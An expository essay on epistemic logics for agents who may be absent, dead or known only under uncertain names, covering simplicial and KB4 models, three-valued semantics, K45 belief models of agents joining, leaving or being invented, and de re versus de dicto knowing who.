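In 2021 Goubault and colleagues conjectured that KB4 with the two extra principles is complete for their simplicial models, and they sketched a proof. They start with the usual model, whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas. This model may contain different worlds that no living agent can tell apart, which a simplicial model does not allow. They then unwind it into a tree whose worlds are paths through the old model, where each step of a path follows a single agent's arrow. In the tree, no two agents can both confuse the same pair of different worlds, so if at least two agents are alive in a world, at least one of them can tell it from any given other world.

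The remaining worlds have only one surviving agent. By the second principle, all the worlds that this agent considers possible satisfy the same formulas, so merging them into a single world doesn't change the truth of any formula. The result corresponds to a simplicial model.

Two years later, Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues published the full proof, for a richer language with an operator D_B for *distributed knowledge*. This is what the members of a group B would know if they pooled their information. D_B φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that shares with it the corners of all the members of B. In this language, the principle about lone survivors is a special case of the more natural principle that the agents alive in a world jointly know everything that is true there. The paper derives this more general principle from two separate axioms and proves completeness for both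 the original models and the more general ones.

This comes close to settling the conjecture. The theorem covers every formula of the original language, since K_a is the same as D for the group containing only a. But a proof of such a formula might use formulas about larger groups, so the theorem does not by itself show that the two original principles suffice. Showing that requires the argument from 2021, which appears to be sound once the merging step is added.

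### What does a dead agent know?

KB4 gives every formula one of two truth values at every world, and it makes K_b φ true for every φ wherever b is dead. Yang (2025), in *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators*, finds it absurd that a dead agent should know a contradiction. One can answer that K_b ⊥ means only that b has no local state in that world. But the convention also affects sentences about living agents. At w4, a knows that c is dead, so K_a K_c φ is true for every φ. For example, "Process a knows that c knows that the clock has stopped" is true there whether or not the clock has stopped.

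To avoid this, one has to write K_a(alive(c) ∧ K_c φ). Goubault and colleagues need similar precautions in their theorem about maps between complexes. The theorem holds only for formulas that never mention what an agent does not know, and in which every basic fact about an agent comes with the condition "if that agent is alive".

The other drawback is that every basic fact needs a truth value, even when it concerns a dead agent. *On Two- and Three-valued Semantics for Impure Simplicial Complexes* (van Ditmarsch, Kuznets and Randrianomentsoa, 2023) calls such values "bogus". If agent a cannot tell a world where agent c is alive and p_c is true from one where c is dead, whether a knows p_c depends on the value the modeller happened to choose for p_c in the second world.

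### Formulas without a truth value

Van Ditmarsch and Kuznets (2021), in *Wanted Dead or Alive*, avoid bogus values by leaving some formulas undefined. Each basic fact in their language belongs to one agent, and p_c is a fact about c's local state. The rules for when a formula has a truth value are:

- p_c has one at the worlds where c is alive;
- ¬φ has one wherever φ does, and φ ∧ ψ wherever both φ and ψ do;
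- K_a φ has one at w if φ has one at some world that a considers possible at w.

K_a φ is then true at w if it has a truth value there and φ is true at every world a considers possible in which φ has a truth value. A dead agent considers no world possible, so it neither knows anything nor fails to know anything. A formula is valid if it is true wherever it has a truth value. If validity required truth at every world, as it usually does, not even p_a ∨ ¬p_a would be valid, because it has no truth value where a is dead.

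Van Ditmarsch and Kuznets suggest reading K_a φ as "as far as I know, φ". At w3, for example, c is dead, so "c's input is 3" has no truth value. Process a still considers w1 and w2 possible, where c is alive and its input is 3, so in this sense a knows that c's input is 3. Axiom T remains valid, but it now means only that what an agent knows is never false.

Randrianomentsoa, van Ditmarsch and Kuznets (2022), in *Impure Simplicial Complexes*, give a complete axiomatization. Both introspection axioms survive. Axiom K and modus ponens do not, and restricted versions have to replace them. To see why K fails, take two worlds that a cannot tell apart. In the first, all three agents are alive and p_b and p_c are true. In the second, b is dead and p_c is false. Then:

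- a knows p_b → p_c, because it is true in the only world where it has a truth value;
- a knows p_b, for the same reason;
- a does not know p_c, because p_c is false in the second world.

An agent may also know two things without knowing their conjunction. Suppose a knows that either b or c has crashed, but not which. p_b is true in the world where b survived, and p_c is true in the world where c survived, so a knows p_b and knows p_c. But p_b ∧ p_c has no truth value in either world, so neither does "a knows p_b ∧ p_c".

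A more basic problem, for anyone interested in who knows who is present, is that the language of 2021 has no formula for "c is alive". A world in which a is unsure whether c is alive can therefore satisfy exactly the same formulas as one in which a is certain of it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call this "a feature, not a problem", but they also study a richer language with basic formulas for "a is alive", "b is alive" and so on. There is a technical reason to prefer the richer language. Logicians compare models using a *bisimulation*, a way of matching their worlds that guarantees matched worlds satisfy the same formulas. *Bisimulation for Impure Simplicial Complexes* (Bílková, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2024) defines one for the richer language and shows with counterexamples that no reasonable standard notion works without the added formulas.

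The two approaches agree on all formulas exactly when the complex is pure, so the whole disagreement concerns absent agents. It is also possible to translate the three-valued language into the two-valued one. In the translation that van Ditmarsch and colleagues give, "a knows p_b" becomes

¬K_a dead(b) ∧ K_a(alive(b) → p_b).

In words, a considers it possible that b is alive, and p_b is true in every world a considers possible where b is alive.

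In the crash example, the two-valued model and the three-valued rules disagree about whether a knows at w1 that b knows c's input. In the two-valued model a does not know this, because of w3. Under the three-valued rules a does. At w1, b knows that c's input is 3. At w2, b is dead, so "b knows that c's input is 3" has no truth value. It has none at w3 either, because c is dead in both of the worlds that b considers possible there. Of the three worlds that a considers possible, the sentence has a truth value only at w1, where it is true, so a counts as knowing it.

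This seems to me the wrong answer.

 

As far as a can tell, c may have crashed before sending its message to b, in which case b has never learned c's input. A modeller can get the right answer by using a different basic fact, "b has received a 3", which belongs to b and is false at w3. But the modeller has to notice that the first formulation was misleading.

### Making the speaker say who is alive

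Yang thinks the trouble lies in sentences like "a knows that b knows that c has p", which do not specify what should happen in worlds where b or c is dead. There are four ways to make the sentence precise:

1. a knows that if b is alive, b knows that if c is alive, c has p.
2. a knows that if b is alive, b knows that c is alive and has p.
3. a knows that b is alive and knows that if c is alive, c has p.
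4. a knows that b is alive and knows that c is alive and has p.

Yang's example has two worlds that a cannot tell apart. In one, b is alive and knows that c is alive and has p; in the other, b is dead. In this example, the first two readings are true and the last two are false. The unclarified sentence K_a K_b p_c is true in both the two-valued and the three-valued semantics.

In the crash example, if p is "has input 3", only the first reading is true at w1. The second is false because b cannot rule out w5, where c is dead, and the last two are false because a cannot rule out w2, where b is dead.

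Yang's language forces the speaker to choose. Knowledge operators and basic facts carry variables, which can stand only for living agents. An agent's name can appear only in an *assignment operator*, which comes in two forms:

- [x := a]φ means that if a is alive, φ is true with x standing for a;
- ⟨x := a⟩φ means that a is alive and φ is true with x standing for a.

The formula after a knowledge operator must introduce all its variables afresh, so the speaker has to deal with each agent's presence again whenever the sentence moves to new worlds. The second reading becomes

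⟨x := a⟩ K_x [y := b] K_y ⟨z := c⟩ p_z.

"Agent a is alive" is written ⟨x := a⟩⊤, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true. Every sentence is either true or false at every world, and no sentence attributes knowledge to a dead agent. Yang also gives a complete axiomatization. Goubault and colleagues mention a similar safeguard from their own work, a language with separate kinds of formulas for agents and for worlds, which cannot express what a dead agent knows.

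The drawbacks of Yang's language are that formulas are longer and that it cannot state basic facts about dead agents. At w5, process b has received c's input, so it would be natural to say that b knows the input was 3 whether or not c has since crashed. But Yang's language allows a basic fact about c only if c is alive, so one must again replace it with a fact about b. Yang replies to Goubault and colleagues that giving dead agents properties makes sense only if *all* basic facts describe what agents did before they died. That is a fair criticism of a general-purpose logic, but the basic facts in the crash example do describe what agents did before they died.

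KB4 can also express all four readings. The third is K_a(alive(b) ∧ K_b(alive(c) → p_c)). For these sentences, then, Yang's language protects against careless formulas but is no more expressive than KB4. A careful modeller can stay with KB4, which keeps modus ponens and axiom K and can express who is alive.

### Unsure but never wrong

No formula in KB4 can describe a living agent who is mistaken about who is present. Suppose Bob is a child sitting very still, and Ann is convinced that he is a doll. If K_a stands for belief, K_a dead(b) should be true. But Ann is alive, and whatever a living agent "knows" in KB4 is true, so dead(b) would follow even though Bob is alive.

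If Ann is convinced that Bob is absent, her arrows from the actual world lead only to worlds without him. By symmetry, one of those worlds has an arrow back to the actual world, and by transitivity the actual world then has an arrow to itself. Since Bob is present in the actual world, Ann would have to consider it possible that he is there.

The crash example avoids such mistakes only because it has a clock and a time limit on messages. Without the time limit, a crashed process looks the same as a very slow one, so if a stops waiting and concludes that c has crashed, that conclusion may be false. KB4 can represent a process that remains unsure, but not one that believes the false conclusion.

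Simplicial models have so far mostly dealt with knowledge, though *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes* (2025) and *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision* (2026) deal with belief. Belief is simpler to represent in Kripke models. Dropping symmetry from KB4 while keeping both introspection axioms gives K45, in which an agent can be absent from some worlds and mistaken in others.

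## How can an agent be wrong about who is present?

K45 is KD45 without axiom D, so its accessibility relations are transitive and Euclidean but may not be serial. At each world, an agent has either a cell, as in KD45, or no arrows. As in KB4, we can read B_b ⊥ as "b is absent".

Two worlds are enough to describe Ann's mistake about Bob. In world 1, the actual world, Bob is a child sitting very still. In world 2 he is a doll. The belief relations are:

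- for Ann, R_a = {(1, 2), (2, 2)};
- for Bob, R_b = {(1, 1)}.

Both relations are transitive and Euclidean. Bob has an arrow from world 1, so he is present there. From world 1, Ann can access only world 2, where Bob has no arrow, so B_a B_b ⊥ is true at world 1, and Ann is wrongly sure that Bob is absent. For the opposite mistake, let world 2 be the actual one and Ann's relation be {(1, 1), (2, 1)}. Ann then wrongly believes that Bob is present, like someone who mistakes a doll for a child.

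As in KB4, agents who are present believe that they are. They also believe, as in KD45, that their own beliefs are true.

### Certainly an agent, possibly an agent

In 2020 Singh and Khemani proposed a way to model such mistakes. One of their examples is a team of three unmanned vehicles that search for survivors and report to one another. If one vehicle fails, the others need a new plan, so each of them needs beliefs about which vehicles are still running. Singh and Khemani add two operators to the language:

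- C_i j, "j is certainly an agent for i", is true at w if j has an arrow from every world that i considers possible at w;
- P_i j, "j is possibly an agent for i", is true at w if j has an arrow from at least one of those worlds.

Agent j has an arrow from a world exactly if ¬B_j ⊥ is true there, so C_i j abbreviates B_i ¬B_j ⊥, and P_i j abbreviates ¬B_i B_j ⊥. On serial frames, both are true at every world for all i and j, so the operators are useful only if j may have no arrows from some worlds.

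The proposal also gives each agent i a set I(i) of *local states*, the worlds that i initially cannot tell apart from the real one. These worlds represent the situation as i sees it, and C_i j holds in the model as a whole if it is true at all of them.

### A model with three agents

Singh and Khemani illustrate the operators with three agents, m, f and g, and three worlds. The basic fact p is true at worlds 1 and 3 and false at world 2.

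| Agent | Belief relation | Local states |
|---|---|---|
| m | {(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3)} | 1 and 2 |
| f | {(1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 3)} | 3 |
| g | {(3, 3)} | 3 |

Let 1 be the actual world.

*m is sure that g is absent.* At 1, m considers 1 and 2 possible. Agent g has no arrow from either, so B_m B_g ⊥ is true and P_m g is false.

At 1, f considers only 3 possible. Since g has an arrow from 3, C_f g is true at 1, which means f is sure that g is present. But g has no arrow from 1, so g is absent there and f is wrong.

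*m knows that they disagree, but f does not.* From both 1 and 2, f can access only 3, so m believes that f is sure of g's presence (B_m C_f g). From 3, m can access only 3, so f believes that m is sure of g's presence too (B_f C_m g).

Singh and Khemani call this a KD45 model, although g's relation is not serial. They answer this objection by saying that the KD45 properties should hold "in a localised manner". If we keep only the arrows within each agent's local states, m's relation becomes {(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2)}, and f's and g's relations both become {(3, 3)}. Each relation is then serial on the worlds that remain.

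That is true, but it does not make the logic KD45. When m believes that g is absent, the belief is about worlds 1 and 2, which the restriction removes from g's relation. The reply also applies to every K45 model, because an agent's arrows within one of its own cells always satisfy KD45. All three relations in the table are transitive and Euclidean, so this is a K45 model.

The local states can also conflict with the arrows. According to Singh and Khemani, m would be the one mistaken if 3 were the actual world, because g is present there. But m's only arrow from 3 is a loop, so m believes at 3 that g is present. To make m mistaken, we have to take m's beliefs from worlds 1 and 2 whichever world is actual. We can avoid local states by adding a world 4, from which m has arrows to 1 and 2, while f and g each have one to 3. At 4, g is present, f believes that g is present, and m is sure that g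 isn't.

### Joining and leaving

When an agent leaves and everyone notices, Singh and Khemani delete its relation, together with any worlds no longer reachable from the other agents' local states. They apply this to the three vehicles in a model with eight worlds, arranged much like those of the muddy children puzzle. Suppose each vehicle is unsure about exactly one of three facts, and each about a different one. If the first vehicle leaves, deleting its arrows splits the worlds into two groups of four with no arrows between them. The fact that only the first vehicle was unsure about is true in one group and false in the other. The remaining vehicles know whether it is true, so the modeller can discard the group where its truth value differs from the actual one.

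When an agent joins and everyone notices, the modeller keeps the same worlds and gives the newcomer arrows from every world to every world. The newcomer cannot tell any of the worlds apart, and the others know this. As a result, the newcomer can have strange doubts. If a fourth agent joined the model in the table, it would consider world 3 possible and so be unsure whether g was present, although world 3 is there only to represent f's mistake.

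A newcomer with beliefs makes the model larger, because the other agents may disagree about what those beliefs are. Singh and Khemani estimate that if each agent wrongly assumes that the newcomer shares its view of the world, the number of worlds grows by a factor of at least the number of agents.

### Inventing an agent

One can lie about a fact, as when a bridge player pretends to hold a certain card, or invent something that does not exist, such as the tooth fairy. Singh and Khemani call the second kind an *ontological* lie and take their main example from *The Gruffalo*, a children's book by Julia Donaldson. A mouse meets a fox who wants to eat it. The mouse makes up a monster called a gruffalo, whose favourite food is fox, and says that they are about to dine together. The fox runs away.

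To represent the lie, the modeller changes the model as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model. The first represents the actual situation and the second what the fox believes.
2. Add the gruffalo to the second copy, as for any agent who joins.
3. Redirect the fox's arrows in the first copy. If the fox had an arrow from s to t, it now has one from the first copy of s to the second copy of t.
4. Move the fox's local states to the second copy and discard any worlds that one can no longer reach.

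Suppose there was one world before the lie, with a loop for the mouse and a loop for the fox. After the lie there are two, s₁ and s₂. The mouse has a loop at each, the fox has arrows from both to s₂, and the gruffalo has a loop at s₂. At s₁, the mouse is sure that there is no gruffalo and that the fox believes there is one. The fox also believes that the mouse believes there is one. The three-world model above has the same pattern, with m for the mouse, f for the fox and g for the gruffalo.

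A false announcement that someone has *left* works in much the same way. In the second copy, the modeller deletes the arrows of the agent who has supposedly left. The liar and that agent know the announcement is false, so the modeller redirects only the other agents' arrows.

Each lie doubles the number of worlds, apart from those the last step discards, so ten lies in a row could multiply that number by 1,024.

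The construction makes listeners completely gullible. Even a fox that had been certain there were no gruffalos would now believe in one, without contradiction, because all its arrows lead to worlds that contain the gruffalo.

### Absent or confused?

The mouse believes that the gruffalo believes everything, just as dead agents do in KB4. To exclude this case, one has to write B_m(¬B_g ⊥ ∧ B_g φ) instead of B_m B_g φ.

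K45 has a further difficulty, because an agent with contradictory beliefs has no accessible worlds either. Even if all agents start with consistent beliefs, true information can make those beliefs inconsistent. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) gives an example with two worlds, in which an agent wrongly believes p and considers only the p-world possible. When someone truthfully announces that p is false, that world disappears and the agent has no accessible worlds left, so "she believes everything". The model was KD45 before the announcement but is only K45 afterwards.

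The same can happen to Ann. Suppose that someone truthfully announces "Bob is here", or ¬B_b ⊥, while she is convinced that he is a doll. The announcement removes world 2, where the formula is false. Both of Ann's arrows led to that world, so she now has none, and B_a ⊥ is true at world 1. If B_a ⊥ means that Ann is absent, then the announcement has made her absent, and Bob, who considers only world 1 possible, now believes that she is.

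*Consistency preservation and crazy formulas in BMS* calls a formula *crazy* if announcing it publicly makes at least one agent's beliefs inconsistent.

An agent can come to have a false belief even if no agent starts with one. *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2015) begins with an S5 model in which three agents know that a box is closed but not which side of the coin inside is up. Then the box opens. Agents 1 and 2 notice, but agent 3 does not and still believes that it is closed. When someone announces to all three that the box is open, agent 3 loses all its arrows, which are its links to the worlds it considers possible. If agent 3 had suspected that the box might have opened, it would have kept some arrows to worlds where the box is open.

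Son and colleagues also give a condition that prevents this for many common actions, including public and private announcements of facts that are not about beliefs. The condition is that, at every world, each agent considers possible some world where the same basic facts hold. But this requires every agent to have an arrow from every world, so it excludes absent agents as well as confused ones.

A more promising solution is to change how agents respond to news. Besides agents who believe whatever they hear, van Ditmarsch describes some who ignore an announcement if they already believe the opposite, and others who accept it and give up enough old beliefs to stay consistent. Neither of these last two kinds loses all its arrows, so if all agents are like this and start with consistent beliefs, B_b ⊥ can only mean that b is absent. Ann would either go on believing that Bob was a doll or change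 her mind. For her to change her mind, the model must specify which worlds she would consider possible if her present beliefs turned out to be wrong, and Bob must be present in at least one of them.

*A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that revises an agent's beliefs when the agent receives new information. But the planner uses KD45 with a fixed list of agents, so all of them are always present.

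*Epistemic Learning Programs* (2013) gives a third way to read a missing arrow: an agent may have no arrows from a world because the modeller has left its beliefs there undetermined. Formulas count only where they are *applicable*, and the laws for applicable formulas are those of KD45. So the arrows of a K45 model do not by themselves show whether an agent is absent, confused or undescribed.

### What the first proposal leaves open

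Singh and Khemani acknowledge that they have no clear treatment of facts about particular agents. In the muddy children puzzle, for example, each basic fact is that a certain child is muddy. If one of the children, Bob, leaves, "Bob is muddy" still has a truth value at every world, which raises the same problem as facts about dead agents in KB4. Singh and Khemani avoid the problem by allowing only facts about the outside world.

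They also don't give an axiom system. This hardly matters for the language without updates, since C_i j and P_i j are abbreviations and the axioms of K45 already cover them. But for the language with updates, we would like laws that relate what is true after an agent joins or leaves to what was true before.

The model does not cover unawareness either, since the mouse has beliefs about what the fox thinks of the gruffalo.

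### Events that add and delete agents

Singh, Lodaya and Khemani (2022) propose such laws in *Changing agents and ascribing beliefs in dynamic epistemic logic*. Dynamic epistemic logic studies how actions change what agents know and believe. It represents an action by an *action frame*, whose points are events instead of worlds. An arrow for agent a from event u to event v means that when u happens, a considers it possible that v is happening. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to happen.

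The worlds of the updated model are pairs (s, u), where s is an old world at which the precondition of u is true. Agent a has an arrow from (s, u) to (t, v) if it had one from s to t and has one from u to v. For example, if Ann whispers something to Carol and Bob does not notice, Bob has an arrow from the event "Ann whispers" to the event "nothing happens".

Singh and colleagues add two kinds of arrows to these frames, one for adding an agent and one for deleting an agent. Suppose John moves out of a dormitory and only the residents of his own hall notice. The event "John leaves" deletes his arrows. Residents of the other halls have an arrow from this event to "nothing happens", which leaves his arrows in place, so they still believe he lives in the dormitory. An agent counts as present wherever it has an accessible world, and Singh and colleagues explicitly give up seriality.

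New agents can acquire beliefs in two ways. The modeller can *ascribe* particular beliefs to them, as the mouse does when it tells the fox what gruffalos like to eat. New agents also *inherit* beliefs from the observers, the agents who perceive the event correctly. A new agent considers a world possible if at least one observer does. Inheritance settles many beliefs that nobody would think to specify, such as whether the gruffalo believes that grass is green.

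Inheritance can conflict with negative introspection (axiom 5). In one example, a warden who believes p meets residents who do not. She adopts their doubts and then considers both p and ¬p possible. But at one of the worlds she inherited from them, she does not consider p possible. So she considers p possible without believing that she does, and axiom 5 fails. Singh and colleagues therefore require only that relations be transitive.

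To keep a newcomer's arrows transitive, the definition of the updated model also adds an arrow wherever the newcomer could get from one world to another in several steps. The axioms do not account for these added arrows. By the axiom for newcomers, an agent who inherits all its beliefs considers a basic fact possible exactly if some observer did, so it believes whatever basic facts *every* observer believes. But a path of several steps can follow one observer's arrows and then another's, so by the definition the newcomer believes only what is *common* belief among the observers.

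The axiom and the definition give different results in the muddy children puzzle. Two children are both muddy, the father has not yet spoken, and a third child arrives in full view of both. Each of the first two knows that at least one of them is muddy, so under the axiom the newcomer believes it too. But it is not yet common knowledge that at least one is muddy, so under the definition the newcomer considers it possible that both are clean.

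The axiom as stated is therefore not sound for the definition. The completeness proof rewrites every formula with updates as one without them. No axiom of this kind allows this rewriting here, because no finite formula built from the belief operators expresses common belief. One could add an operator for common belief, or drop the extra arrows and give up transitivity. The problem does not arise if the newcomer has a single observer and inherits all its beliefs from that observer.

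A follow-up, *Two Ways to Scare a Gruffalo* (2023), adds actions such as forgery and discusses their use in planning. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig, 2019) takes a different approach to planning, in which formulas can quantify over agents, as in "some agent knows that the door is blocked". But its models have the same agents in every world, so this approach does not by itself represent mistakes about who exists.

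### The gruffalo turns up

Singh and colleagues also model the rest of Donaldson's story, apart from the snake. The mouse deceives the fox and then the owl, neither of whom knows that the other has heard of the gruffalo. The model represents the gruffalo's appetite by the fox's absence. The fox imagines a gruffalo that considers possible a world where it has eaten the fox, so the fox has no arrows in that world.

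Then the mouse meets a real gruffalo and comes to believe that it exists, but the fox and the owl do not notice this event. The mouse offers to show the gruffalo how much the other animals fear mice. The fox runs away when it meets the two of them, because it still believes what the mouse told it about gruffalos. The gruffalo thinks that the fox is afraid of the mouse.

This works because the model uses the same letter, g, for the creature the mouse invented and the one it later meets. If they had different letters, the fox's belief that the invented creature eats foxes would not make the fox afraid of the one the mouse meets.

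## What if agents do not know who is who?

The model of the gruffalo story works only because the letter g stands for the same agent in every world, as each agent's letter does in S5, KB4 and K45. The language can express Ann's doubt about whether Bob is present, but not her doubt about which person in the room is Bob.

Wang and Seligman use a murder story to show what this leaves out. Charles, a passer-by, sees Bob kill Adam, and Dave reads about it the next day. In a sense, both know that Bob killed Adam. But Charles may never have heard either man's name, so he might not be able to answer the question "Did Bob kill Adam?" Dave could answer it, but he would not recognize either man.

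Charles knows of a particular man that this man is the killer, which is *de re* knowledge (about the thing). Dave knows that the killer is whoever is named "Bob", which is *de dicto* knowledge (about what is said). In standard epistemic logic, "Bob killed Adam" is a single formula m, so K_c m and K_d m represent both men as having the same knowledge.

### Names that change hands between worlds

Wang and Seligman separate agents from their names. Their models contain a set of worlds, a set of agents, and an equivalence relation for each agent. At each world, the model specifies which properties the agents have and which agent each name refers to. Names are *non-rigid*, so a name may refer to different agents at different worlds. An agent may have several names at a world, or none.

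The language also has variables, x, y and so on. Once a variable stands for an agent, it stands for that agent at every world. The *assignment operator* connects names with variables:

- [x := b]φ is true at w if φ is true at w when x stands for the agent who has the name b at w;
- K_b φ is true at w if φ is true at every world considered possible by the agent who has the name b at w.

The operator comes from the logic of computer programs, where it describes giving a variable a value. Kooi's *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic* had already combined it with knowledge operators, and Wang and Seligman work with a small fragment of that logic. (Yang's similar-looking operators have a different job, which is to mark who is alive.)

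Three worlds are enough for the murder. Let i be the man Charles saw and j some other man:

| World | Who killed Adam | Who has the name "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | i | i |
| 2 | i | j |
| 3 | j | j |

At world 1, Charles considers 1 and 2 possible, because he saw i do it but does not know i's name. Dave considers 1 and 3 possible, because he knows that Bob did it but not which man Bob is. Let k(x) mean that x killed Adam. Then at world 1:

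- K_d k(b) is true. At both of Dave's worlds, the man with the name "Bob" is the killer.
- [x := b]K_d k(x) is false. Here x stands for i, and i is innocent at world 3.
- [x := b]K_c k(x) is true, because i is the killer at both of Charles's worlds.
- K_c k(b) is false. At world 2 the name belongs to j, who is innocent there.

The position of the operator determines where we look up the name. To evaluate [x := b]K_c k(x), we look up b once, at the actual world, and then check whether k holds of that man in every world Charles considers possible. To evaluate K_c k(b), we look up b separately in each of those worlds. If Charles and Dave shared what they know, they could rule out worlds 2 and 3, and would then know that the man Charles saw is Bob.

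The name "Bob" can refer to different agents in different worlds because the worlds here represent what Dave cannot rule out, and he cannot rule out that the name belongs to j. Some philosophers would object that a proper name refers to the same individual in every possible world, unlike a non-rigid description such as "the tallest person in the room". Saul Kripke made that view standard, but it concerns what could have happened to Bob rather than what Dave knows about who Bob is.

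The same notation defines *knowing who b is*:

[x := b]K_a(x = b).

In words, the agent who actually has the name b also has it at every world a considers possible. Neither Charles nor Dave knows who Bob is in this sense. An agent can also know who b is without knowing who c is, even if b and c name the same person. In 1962 Hintikka had expressed knowing who b is with a quantifier, as ∃x K_a(x = b), "there is someone whom a knows to be b". For knowledge the two formulas are equivalent, since what a knows is true and so x must be the actual b. For belief they differ, because someone who mistakes a stranger for Bob satisfies the belief version of Hintikka's formula but not the belief version of the first formula.

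### What the broken robot needs to know

The distinction matters more when one agent reasons about another's knowledge. In 1995 Adam Grove described a robot, a, that has broken down and broadcast a call for help. Another robot, b, is responsible for repairs but may not have heard. If a knows that b knows that a needs help, it can wait. Otherwise it should try something else. Let H(x) mean that x needs help. Wang and Seligman distinguish four things that a might know:

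1. K_a K_b H(a): whichever robot has the name b knows that whichever robot has the name a needs help.
2. [x := a]K_a K_b H(x): whichever robot has the name b knows that this robot, the broken one, needs help.
3. [y := b]K_a K_y H(a): that robot, the one responsible for repairs, knows that whichever robot has the name a needs help.
4. [x := a][y := b]K_a K_y H(x): that robot knows that this robot needs help.

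The first and third are not enough for agent a to wait. If b has heard "a needs help" but cannot tell which of two silent machines is a, b may go to the wrong one. The second removes this problem, but if a does not know that b is the name of the repair robot, a still has no reason to expect help from b.

Even the fourth is not quite enough, since a could know of a particular machine that it has noticed the breakdown without knowing that this machine does repairs. A formula closer to what a needs uses the name r for "the repair robot", whichever machine that is. Then [x := a]K_a K_r H(x) means that a knows that whichever machine does the repairs knows that this robot needs help. But help will still not come if the repair robot does not realise that it is the repair robot.

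### Not knowing one's own name

Introspection can fail for an agent who does not know that a name refers to her. Suppose Ann has won a lottery but has not checked her ticket, and let a be the name "the winner". In world 1, the actual world, Ann has won. In world 2, which she cannot tell apart from world 1, Bob has won. It is raining in both worlds, and Ann knows this because she is outdoors. In world 2, Bob is in a windowless room and considers it possible that he is in world 3, where it is dry.

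At world 1 the winner knows that it is raining, because the winner is Ann, and Ann knows it. But the winner does not know that the winner knows it, because Ann considers world 2 possible, and there the winner is Bob, who does not know whether it is raining. So K_a p → K_a K_a p fails at world 1. Negative introspection fails in the same way for a fact that Ann does not know at world 1 but Bob knows at world 2.

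Ann can still introspect on her own knowledge. If a variable replaces the name, K_x p → K_x K_x p is valid, because x stands for Ann at every world. Introspection also holds for the name if she knows that it is hers, that is, if [x := a]K_a(x = a) is true. Axiom T holds for both names and variables, because whoever has the name a at a world considers that world possible.

Exchanging two names for the same agent can also make a true sentence false. If a and b name the same person, "a is tall" and "b is tall" are both true or both false, but "Carol knows that a is tall" may be true while "Carol knows that b is tall" is false. The system that Wang and Seligman prove complete therefore allows such exchanges only outside knowledge operators. It states both introspection axioms only for variables.

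Who a name refers to can also depend on the speaker. In an example from *Epistemic Logic with Agentically Non-rigid Designators* (Naumov and Zhang, 2025), Alice is Chris's boss, Brittany is Alice's buddy and Doug is Chris's buddy. If we start from Chris, "boss knows buddy is sick" could mean that Alice knows Brittany is sick, that Chris knows Brittany is sick, or that Alice knows Doug is sick. Naumov and Zhang give each reading its own operator. They prove that the operator for the third reading, together with a device for "the person I call …", can define the other two, but that the other two cannot define it. In their models, who such a name refers to depends on the speaker but not on the world.

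### Knowing who, and under which name

Epstein and Naumov (2021), in *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who*, doubt that the distinction between de re and de dicto is deep. In 1981 a sheriff's spokesman in California announced that the police knew who had committed a double murder, namely the man who had attacked another couple 22 months earlier, whom deputies called the "Night Stalker". It took the police almost 40 years to discover that he was also the "East Area Rapist" and a former police sergeant named DeAngelo. Whether the spokesman knew who the killer was depends on which names count as an answer. In their view, the four readings of the robot example likewise differ only in whether one uses the names a and b or the names "broken robot" and "maintenance robot".

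They therefore define "knowing who" relative to a stock of names. An agent knows who has a property if the stock contains a name that, at every world the agent cannot rule out, refers only to those who have the property. Whether an agent knows who has the property thus depends on which names are in the stock. If it included the name "the murderer", everyone who knew that there had been a murder would know who did it.

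The objection is fair in one respect. Charles identifies the killer by his face, and if the killer has an identical twin, "the man with this face" is another name that could refer to either twin. Nothing in Wang and Seligman's models determines what makes someone in one world the same person as someone in another, so the modeller has to stipulate it. But Epstein and Naumov's definition also needs a stipulation, about which names count, and we still need to be able to express the difference between Charles and Dave.

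In *An Egocentric Logic of De Dicto and De Re Knowing Who*, Epstein, Naumov and Tao later gave the two kinds of knowledge separate operators. An agent knows de re who has a property if some particular agent has it at every world she cannot rule out. The paper proves that neither operator can be defined from the other, even using "knows" and "for all agents". In one of its examples, from the party game Mafia, one of three players is secretly the mafia and has silently chosen a victim. Another player, b, knows that the mafia knows de re who the victim is. So b knows de dicto who has this knowledge (the mafia), but not de re, because b does not know which player is the mafia.

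### Quantifying over agents

In Wang and Seligman's language one has to refer to agents one at a time. Von Wright had already suggested in 1951 that a logic of knowledge could deal with "known to somebody" and "unknown to everybody". Grove and Halpern developed operators for "everyone knows" and "someone knows" in the early 1990s, and Grove added quantifiers over agents in 1995. *Term-modal logic*, which Fitting, Thalmann and Voronkov introduced in 2001, allows any term of first-order logic on the knowledge operator, not only variables. If f(a) is "a's father", then

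K_f(a) ¬∀x K_x φ

means that a's father knows that not everyone knows φ. As *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* (2022) points out, "every doctor knows φ" becomes ∀x(doctor(x) → K_x φ), so one can say what the doctors know without listing them. Names can stand for groups as well.

Variables also make descriptions shorter. In planning, a single schema can describe any agent's move between any two neighbouring rooms. Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues note that a language without variables needs a separate model for each combination. For example, it needs n² − n models to describe putting one of n blocks on top of another.

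These gains do not by themselves free anyone from the assumption that agents are present everywhere. Naumov and Tao, in *Everyone Knows That Someone Knows*, add quantifiers to S5 but keep one set of agents for all worlds. As a result, this version of the Barcan formula (after the logician Ruth Barcan) is a theorem of their system:

∀x K_a φ → K_a ∀x φ.

According to the formula, if Ann knows of each agent that they have a ticket, then she knows that every agent has one. In real life she might not know this, because she might suspect that there is someone she has not counted. The formula expresses the assumption that she cannot suspect this.

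It fails if the quantifier also changes whose knowledge is in question. Naumov and Tao give an example with two agents, here called Ann and Bob, and three worlds, w, u and v, where p is true at w and u but not at v. Ann cannot tell w from u, and Bob cannot tell u from v. At w both know p, and each knows that they themselves know it. But Ann considers u possible, where Bob does not know p, so she does not know that everyone knows p.

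Wang and Seligman also use the same set of agents in every world, so Charles can wonder which man is Bob but not whether either man exists. They leave models with changing sets of agents to future work. Wei (2019) describes such models in *Call Me by Your Name*, in which agents have KB4 relations. Names in these models are still non-rigid, so an agent can be unsure both who someone is and whether they exist.

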